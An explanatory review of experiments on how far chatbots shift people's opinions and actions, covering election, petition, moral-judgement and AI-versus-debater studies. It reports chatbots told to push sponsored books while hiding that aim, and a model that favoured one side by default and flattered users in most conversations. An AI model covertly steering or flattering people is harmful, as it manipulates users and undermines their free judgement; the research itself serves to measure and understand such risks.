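# How persuasive conversational AI can become, and how much familiarity with the target matters

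## What is being measured when we ask how persuasive an AI is?

Conversational AI persuasion is the use of chatbots to change what people think or do through back-and-forth conversation, usually in text. The chatbot replies almost at once, and its replies push toward a position that somebody chose beforehand. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Experiments can test how persuasive these conversations are, but the results depend heavily on what the experimenters count as persuasion.

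The chatbots are large language models. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, until they can continue almost any piece of writing, including one side of a conversation. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to shape how the model behaves, such as how polite it is, how long its answers run, or how well it persuades. A prompt is the text that a model receives before it replies. Some of it comes from the user and some from whoever set up the system, often hidden from the user. In a persuasion experiment, the hidden part specifies the position to argue for and may add a strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence.

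### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence someone's beliefs, attitudes or behavioural intentions through communication. Some writers also apply the word to force and threats, while others reserve it for appeals to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) falls between these positions, using "persuasion" to cover rational persuasion, manipulation, and acts that mix the two. That usage best fits the experiments on AI.

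*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the process used. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and reasons, and leaves the target free to weigh them. A manipulator bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. A chatbot that sets out the evidence on a vaccine's side effects is persuading rationally. If it tells a worried parent that good parents don't ask such questions, it is manipulating them, even if they end up with the same opinion. The paper treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

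A coercer, by contrast, leaves the target only one acceptable choice and relies on them to choose sensibly, as when a mugging victim hands over a wallet to avoid being hurt. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adopts this definition of coercion.

Persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Most people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though it tricks nobody. Exaggerating a product's benefits is a counterexample to the pressure theory, because it involves trickery but no pressure.

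A before-and-after opinion score doesn't show what changed a person's mind. A ten-point shift could come from true evidence, false evidence or guilt. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately by examining what the model wrote.

### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

If a city proposes a charge for driving into its centre, a resident may come to believe that the charge would reduce traffic (a belief), favour it (an attitude), plan to sign a petition for it (an intention), and then sign (behaviour). A conversation can change one of these without changing the next. On one standard account, the Theory of Planned Behavior, as Hölbling and colleagues summarise it, this is because intentions depend on attitudes but also on what people think others approve of and whether they feel able to act. A resident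 who favours the charge may still not sign if their neighbours all drive and seem likely to disapprove.

Most experiments on AI measure attitudes because rating scales are easy to use, but a change in attitude may not predict a change in action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both and found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on actions across its experimental conditions. Other studies measure only how convincing people found a message. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may overstate success, and they preferred measures closer to real change wherever a study offered them.

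### The standard experiment

Gausen, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, defines influence in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both having a conversation with an AI and not having it.

Researchers get around this with a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to different conditions, so that later differences between the groups reflect the conditions plus some random noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) follow the usual sequence. British adults recruited online passed a short writing test, read a consent form, gave some facts about themselves and received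 one randomly chosen political issue. They rated their opinion on three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained it in their own words. Those in the main condition then talked with a model instructed to persuade them. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten; the average was seven, which took about nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same opinion questions.

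The other group, the control group, has no persuasive conversation. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 people rate the statement "The government should cap rents". A computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for the cap and the other half to one that talks about cooking.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent-cap conversation | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Cooking conversation | 50 | 52 | +2 |

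The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. Here it is 62 − 52, or 10 percentage points. The AI can't be credited with the full 12-point rise, because the cooking group also rose by 2 points without anyone trying to persuade it. Perhaps the questions made people think about their own rent, or a news story broke that afternoon. Whatever the cause, it presumably lifted the other group too, since people were assigned to the groups at random.

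Opinions in the control group sometimes barely change. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94 among people who talked to no AI, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position. But the correlation could be that high even if everyone's opinion had shifted by the same amount, so subtracting the control group's change is still worthwhile.

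The choice of control also changes what the measured effect means. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a chat with ChatGPT on a neutral topic, so their effects include everything that a persuasive conversation does beyond chatting. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some control participants watched a non-political video. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants a set of cards with one-sided arguments, which were themselves persuasive. Their comparison measures what the AI conversation adds beyond reading such arguments, so the effect would probably be smaller.

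If people are asked for their opinions beforehand, they may notice the repeated question and stick to their first answer, or guess what the study is about. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this with six political science experiments and 13,163 American adults. They found that asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller and the estimates much more precise, and they recommend doing so in most cases.

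### Reading the numbers

An effect of 10 points is a change in the average, and it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose ten people would have averaged 52 without the rent-cap conversation: five opponents at 30 and five supporters at 74. If the conversation moves everyone up by 10, the opponents finish at 40 and the supporters at 84. The average rises to 62, but nobody crosses the midpoint of 50. If instead two opponents jump from 30 to 80 and the other eight people don't move, the average is also 62, but one person in five has switched. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, raised the same concern about voters who move from 100 to 98, and asked for a separate analysis of those who crossed 50.

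Percentage points also have other meanings, so effects with the same number can differ in size across measures. When Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report an effect on petition signing, the points are shares of people, so an effect of 10 means ten extra signatures per hundred participants. In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, one point is one extra penny donated per person out of a £1 bonus.

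Averages also combine people whose views have very different amounts of room to move. Somebody who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points. Researchers therefore often report the effect among initial opponents separately, and it tends to be larger. In the *Levers* experiments, it was 15.2 points among opponents and 9.4 among all participants. Some researchers also count how many opponents switch sides. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of opponents who talked to the AI did so. That share needs to be compared with the share in a control group, because some opponents may cross the midpoint without being persuaded.

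Every estimate comes from a limited number of people, and different participants would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of *n* people each, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) to either side of the estimate, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

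If final opinions on rent caps have a standard deviation of 30 and each group has 1,000 people, the interval around the 10-point effect runs from about 7.4 to 12.6. If the first rating correlates with the final one at 0.8, adjusting for it cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 30 to 18 and narrows the interval to between 8.4 and 11.6. Getting the same precision from final ratings alone would take nearly three times as many people. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect. The interval reflects only chance variation, so a biased study can have a very narrow one.

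A follow-up survey asks the same people again weeks or months later. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains. If the rent-cap group is 10 points above the control group on the day and 4 points above it a month later, persistence is 40%. Participants who return may differ from those who don't, so the fair comparison uses the immediate effect among those who return. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persistence at one month in the *Levers* experiments and at five to ten months in their comparison of AI with expert humans.

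### What survey experiments leave out

The participants are paid volunteers, so they have a reason to keep reading when other people might close a chatbot they found tiresome. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who signed up, but it gives no information about those who never would have, who may be harder to persuade. In the election experiment, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People outside a study may have no such warning, and it is hard to predict whether that would make them easier to persuade or just less attentive.

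Results also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and the results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

Another limitation is the reliance on self-reports. Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort and commits people to nothing. Signing a real petition with a name and email address is better evidence of persuasion, though Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the actions they measured still required fairly little of participants. Researchers also cannot ethically talk participants into choices that would seriously harm them, which limits what they can measure.

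Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. A control group only partly protects against this, because someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for rent caps can guess the hoped-for answer far more easily than someone who has been discussing an unrelated topic. However, *Demand effects in survey experiments* describes tests with more than 12,000 participants and argues that online surveys have features that guard against the problem. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later work and conclude that the likely impact is limited. Follow-ups also help, because an opinion that is still different months later is hard to explain as politeness during the original session.

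### Three parts of familiarity

Experiments of this kind nearly always pair strangers, but much real persuasion happens between people with some history, such as friends who message each other or doctors who write to their patients. "Familiarity" is a loose word for that history. It covers how much contact the two have had, how much the target trusts or likes the persuader, and how much the persuader knows about the target.

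Knowledge of a person, their trust and a history of contact with them usually grow together, which makes them easy to confuse. A new doctor with your full medical records knows a great deal about you, and you may extend some trust because of the white coat, but the two of you have never spoken. An old friend who has never discussed politics with you has decades of contact with you and a lot of your trust, but may have no idea what you think about immigration or taxes, or why. If that friend changes your mind about taxes, detailed knowledge of your views on tax can't be the explanation.

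The same separation applies to AI. Gausen describes two ways a relationship could help an AI persuade a user, through the rapport it has built with them and through what it has learned about them. An experimenter can supply the information without the rapport. In the *Levers* experiments, some participants talked to a model whose prompt already contained their initial rating and their stated reasons, so it had information about them but no shared past. Fitting what is said to such information is called personalisation, and a persuader can have the information without using it well. Researchers can also vary contact alone, by randomly assigning some people to one conversation and others to twenty. Trust is harder to isolate because it tends to grow out of information and contact. In the typical experiment all three start close to zero, since each participant has one conversation with an unfamiliar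 program that has little information beyond what they type.

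## How far does one conversation with an AI move a stranger?

A five- to ten-minute conversation with an AI can shift a stranger's opinion by as little as a point or two or as much as about 15 points on a 0–100 scale. Much of this variation seems to depend on how settled the opinion was beforehand. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how these conversations affect what people do, and in one shopping experiment the effects were much larger than in political experiments.

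### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. First, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why. The researchers put these answers into the chatbot's prompt. The conversation lasted three rounds of messages, or about eight minutes. The team ran similar experiments, on policy issues only, around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

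No participant in these three experiments had a neutral conversation, so the results are differences between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's.

| | People compared | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | 95% interval | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
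| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only the standard chatbot, not versions the researchers restricted, for example by telling the model to avoid facts. When the researchers asked Polish participants about a run-off between the two candidates, the gaps in stated votes rose to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

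If the two chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, each would account for half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. These halved figures are more comparable to effects measured against a neutral control group, such as the 9.4 points in the British *Levers* experiments.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points. On their reading of the evidence, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Halving the chatbot figure shrinks the chatbots' lead over advertising but probably doesn't eliminate it. During the session, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the Trump chatbot.

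Most of the movement in candidate preference came from people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. In the United States, supporters who talked with their own candidate's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked with the rival's. At least half of supporters had already put their likelihood at 100%. Among the rest, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no reliable overall effect on turnout intentions.

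### Why the American effect was smaller

The American gap was less than a third of the Canadian and Polish ones, most likely because Americans had already made up their minds. Presidential nominees are among the best-known people in politics, as a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out, and people rarely change their opinions of Trump in particular.

The data fit this explanation. In the United States, a statistical model based mainly on people's starting preference and the chatbot they met accounted for 94% of the variation in final preference, compared with about 79% in both Canada and Poland. American preferences were more spread out to begin with, which by itself raises the percentage and explains some of the difference, but the higher American figure still leaves less movement for a conversation to cause.

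A fourth experiment by the same team is evidence against the idea that Americans resist persuasion in general. About 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject few voters would have heard years of campaigning about. Among those without a strong view, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" finished 22.7 points above people who talked to one arguing for "no". For people with strong views, the experiment also included neutral conversations. Compared with these conversations, the persuasive chatbot moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it. Only 99 strong opponents took part, and the interval around their effect runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

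A difference in design also explains a little of the American shortfall. Half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personal qualities, and these produced roughly half the gap that conversations about policy did. But even the policy gap was only about 3.8 points.

### What remained a month later

More than a month after the American experiment, 84% of participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained. If the conversation had no lasting effect on the people who didn't return, the estimate falls to 25%.

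These estimates come from checking whether people who moved further on the day were also further from their starting point a month later. The researchers argue that little besides the conversation could have changed someone's preference within eight minutes. That is reasonable, but the method loses some of the protection of random assignment. When the Harris and Trump groups were compared directly at follow-up, the gap between them was 26% of the original, or about three-quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many people. Stated votes for Harris still differed by 3.0 points between the groups, while stated votes for Trump hardly differed. Some of the effect probably lasted, but it was so small to begin with that what remains is hard to measure.

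### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai had to take their advertising figures from other research. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le instead tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. Their two experiments involved 19,145 Americans and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college fees for immigrants living in the country illegally.

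In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the lower fees, while others talked to a chatbot that did the same. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase shifted support by 13.6 points. The matching video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from one of their earlier studies.

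These numbers look far larger than Lin's, but they are shares of people, because the researchers divided answers on a five-point scale into supporters and everyone else. The issues were also narrower than a presidential race. The video advertisement took much less time than the typical conversation, which had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so the video may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

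The November 2025 experiment used newer models and always had the chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Average effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude models had the largest average effects and Grok the smallest in both experiments, but the November averages are uncertain enough that their exact order could be due to chance. All the models had more success moving people towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. The people on each side were different to begin with, so this gap could come from the models, the participants or the two issues. The researchers measured the effects straight after the conversation, so they can't tell how much of them lasted.

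Slightly earlier evidence showed almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. When Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies available by May 2025, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on a scale where answers have a standard deviation of 30. However, seven of their twelve comparisons tested a single written message rather than a conversation, and most of those messages came from versions of GPT-3. Results also varied a lot between studies. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a current model is in conversation.

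### Moral judgements

People expect to hear arguments about elections and policies. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal subject, moral judgment. They asked 53 young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

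The chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Among the 26 people with data for both directions, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings among all 47 people who returned fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The immediate shifts were about 16% of the scale's width towards strictness and 6% towards leniency. Ratings of the control scenarios barely changed.

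These results are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. People who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one the next time, with or without a conversation (regression to the mean). The flat average in the control scenarios doesn't rule this out, because they mixed high and low starting ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. A study in which the chatbot sometimes argued away from the middle would be more convincing.

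The paper also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings could easily be due to chance. The influence was narrow, too. Ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished shifted slightly at first, and the overall difference from the control scenarios had disappeared by the follow-up. Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, the researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

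### Influence without an instruction to persuade

The chatbots in all of these experiments were instructed to change people's minds, unlike most chatbots people use. *The AI's Poker Face* comes closer to ordinary use. In it, 616 British adults either spoke aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes or, in the control group, recorded a short statement of their own views. Both groups rated feminism before and afterwards, from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far").

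In two conditions, the researchers gave the model a position to maintain but didn't ask it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction, and those who heard that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. In a third condition, the model had no assigned position, but opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 0–100 scale, these shifts would be 9.6, 3.8 and 3.7 points.

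The shift in the third condition suggests that the model favored one side by default. It also argued that side better, introducing new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and 88% when it argued the opposite. It was also more likely to hedge or change the subject in the second case.

Participants didn't notice the difference, and rated the model as similarly persuasive whichever position it took. According to coding done mostly by another AI, the model flattered users or avoided really challenging them in at least 87% of conversations. When it did, participants tended to find the conversation more pleasant and feel more strongly that they had heard persuasive arguments, but this behavior didn't predict whether their opinions changed. This supports Hölbling and colleagues' warning about studies that only ask people how convincing they found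 a message.

The experiment covers one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Good arguments for one side may be easier to find, and some people may have given the more feminist answer after the conversation because they felt it was the respectable one. Researchers would need to repeat the test on many topics to learn how often everyday chatbots nudge people this way.

### Signing petitions and giving money

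The best evidence on whether a conversation changes what people do comes from two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign petitions for real causes, including proportional representation, better treatment of breeding pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Participants talked to a model for an average of seven minutes, either about the petition or about a neutral subject such as recycling, and could then sign on a separate page. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and pressed the final button.

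In September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In March 2026, with newer models and prompts designed to produce action, it raised signing by 19.7 points. Effects on money were smaller. In the September experiment, people could donate from a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus. It also led them to make 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that earned up to £3 for the cause, but this result depended heavily on one petition about child poverty. In March, participants chose where to send 25p of the researchers' money, and the conversation raised the share choosing the petition's sponsor by 6.1 points.

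The same conversations hardly changed what people thought. In March, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which would be 4 or 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30. One reason is that the changes in attitude came mainly from people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Someone who has long thought that breeding pigs deserve more space doesn't need to be persuaded of it, but may never have signed a petition about it.

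This also helps explain why effects on attitudes and on actions showed little correlation. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the September experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in March, it was 0.18. With so few data points, a moderate link is still possible, and a rough 95% interval around the September figure runs from −0.5 to just over 0.5.

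The comparison between individual strategies is more convincing. Prompting the model to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes the most in March but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. All eight worked, with modest differences between them, so getting someone into the conversation probably matters more than the choice of technique.

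These actions took so little effort that we can't assume the same conversation could get a fifth of people to change their diet or accept a vaccine they had refused.

### Choosing a sponsored book

An AI can influence people more when they are shopping, because shoppers often have no firm preference and want a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick one to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

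| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

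Participants named the books they thought had been promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. Labels didn't help much. The 5.7-point drop with labels could be chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of around 12 points. Telling the model to hide its aim made it less effective, but the rate was still nearly double that on the search page, and only 15% of the people who used this version said they had noticed any bias.

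These effects are much larger than the political ones, but the decision was also much easier to influence. Nobody had to abandon a belief, and one novel may be about as appealing as another. The books also weren't worth much to participants, since nearly everyone in a pilot gave up their book for $2. In the main experiment, between 30% and 39% kept the book when offered $1, with no reliable difference between conditions. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it any less. Once the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues also found no significant differences between the five models they tested, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

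### What survives outside a paid survey

Few of the paid participants in these experiments left early. In the petition experiments, 3 to 4% dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a conversation. In Canada, about 10% of those who completed the opening questions didn't finish. A voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign can ignore it or stop replying after one message.

Even paid participants put in little effort. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the typical person typed 68 words in the whole conversation, or around ten per turn. Participants in the petition experiments earned roughly £12 an hour, so seven minutes of their time cost about £1.40. At that rate, each extra signature cost between £7 and £11 in conversation time alone. A campaign doesn't pay its audience by the hour, but it still has to get people to spend that time in conversation.

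Response rates can therefore matter more than persuasive skill. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 2,000 of them hold a full conversation that moves them by 5 points on average. The average shift across the whole list is a tenth of a point. The campaign would need one person in ten to finish the conversation to match an advertisement that moved every recipient by half a point.

The people who reply would also differ from those who don't. If most of them already favour the candidate, AI texting will have few minds to change, but the petition results suggest that such people are the easiest to persuade to act. AI texting might then do more to raise turnout and money than to win new supporters.

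None of these experiments shows how many voters would answer a campaign's AI texts. A campaign in the 2026 US midterms could have found out by choosing at random whom to text, recording who replied and how long they kept texting, and surveying everyone on the list, including those who never replied.

It also matters whether people know what the chatbot is for. Nature Asia says that participants in the election experiments knew this, but that seems to conflict with the methods Lin and colleagues describe for the American experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how humans and AI interact, then disclosed in the debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade. A campaign's text message would normally carry a candidate's name, which might make people warier. Voters also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and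 a rival's message the next day could undo some of the effect.

A persuader has little trouble getting people's attention when it is a tool they already use. Salvi and colleagues cite figures showing that between 30% and 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. These people start the conversation themselves and stay until they have an answer, so a company promoting a product would not have to persuade them to talk.

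## Can an AI out-persuade skilled people?

In text conversations, AI models shift strangers' opinions about 5 or 6 points further on a 0–100 scale than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. The AI's lead seems to come largely from how much information it can fit into a few minutes of chat. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared when the researchers checked again months later.

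Most earlier comparisons set AI against crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people a ten-question quiz and a chat partner who argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for winning them over. People chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% with a human persuader. The gap was about 10 points when the persuader argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 points for the right one, and it narrowed as the quiz went on. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the humans only at arguing for wrong answers. But few people care much about a trivia answer, and the persuaders had no particular skill, so we can't tell from this experiment how AI would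 compare with experts arguing about politics.

### The people the AI competed with

In the new experiments, 295 people did the persuading. Some were ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Others had won a four-round persuasion tournament, in which they learned after each round only whether they had advanced. A third group were world championship debaters. They each had about five practice conversations with real participants, roughly an hour and a half in total, to get used to the chat system and how people on it respond. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

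For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations for various causes. The canvassers saw the issues a week in advance, earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

Everyone argued about the same ten British policy questions, including assisted dying, the state pension age, the monarchy and whether museums should return objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. Each statement included a drawback, so someone who agreed with raising the pension age, for example, also had to accept that more people in demanding jobs would work into their late 60s.

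Human and AI persuaders were online at the same time, and a web application randomly assigned each target on arrival to a human persuader, a persuasive AI or a neutral control chat. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical persuasive conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

The researchers used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI across the four experiments. In the opinion experiments, they prompted the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier *Levers* experiments. The models therefore started with a tested strategy, while the debaters had no feedback on how persuasive they were.

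### The size of the AI's lead

The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the neutral chat (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5). The AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5), or nearly 13 in total. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on these and similar results, puts the AI's lead over the elite debaters at about 5 points too. The AI also out-persuaded the laypeople.

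Using live human persuaders created practical problems that could have favoured the AI. Targets assigned to a human had to wait until one was free, and were more likely never to get a conversation. In the first two experiments, they were also more likely to drop out after being matched. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and it remained above zero. Persuaders who held several conversations in a row were as effective at the end as at the start, so fatigue doesn't explain the AI's lead either.

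It is harder to know how well these experts represent their professions. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, or around 50 per canvasser. The analysis accounts for differences in skill between canvassers, but all 19 came from one firm, where their job is to raise money rather than change views on pensions or immigration.

### Coaching the debaters

Competitive debaters learn to persuade judges, which may be a different skill from changing a stranger's mind in an online chat. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in a conversation.

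The AI stayed ahead even though the debaters could now study a more successful approach, which makes it less likely that they had lost the first time simply because they misjudged the task. But seeing what an AI would have written doesn't enable a person to write it during a conversation. Someone arguing for a higher pension age may know that life expectancy statistics would help, but they still have to remember them and type them out while the other person waits.

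### An AI at human speed

The same experiment included an AI that the researchers restricted to match the debaters' averages from the first experiment, about 51 words per message and 92 seconds to reply.

The delays were easy to add, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by setting a new target every day:

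next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. If it averages 42 for the second half, its overall average will match the debaters' average of 51, though any single message could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

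With these limits in place, the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI. The restricted AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37 without the limits. In a six-turn conversation, that is about two claims per message instead of six.

Targets also rated the arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with each rating falling by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by about half as much, while their rating of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5 points. If the AI's advantage had come from warmth, feeling understood and enjoyment would more likely have fallen the most.

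The human groups fit the same pattern. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation, the researchers found a difference of only about a point between humans and AI, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that how much a persuader can write in the available time matters, but it doesn't show that facts are the reason. The limits made the AI's messages shorter and slower as well as less informative. Six replies at 92 seconds each meant more than nine minutes of waiting, which may have bored people or broken their concentration. Testing one AI that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones quickly would help separate these explanations.

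The comparison across groups has a similar weakness, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. A persuader who makes more claims probably also answers more objections and gives longer explanations. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the writing together, length no longer reliably predicted success, but expressions of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", did. That analysis is also correlational, and a trivia question with two answers leaves less room for evidence than an argument about immigration. Experiments that vary how much information a model gives are a better test.

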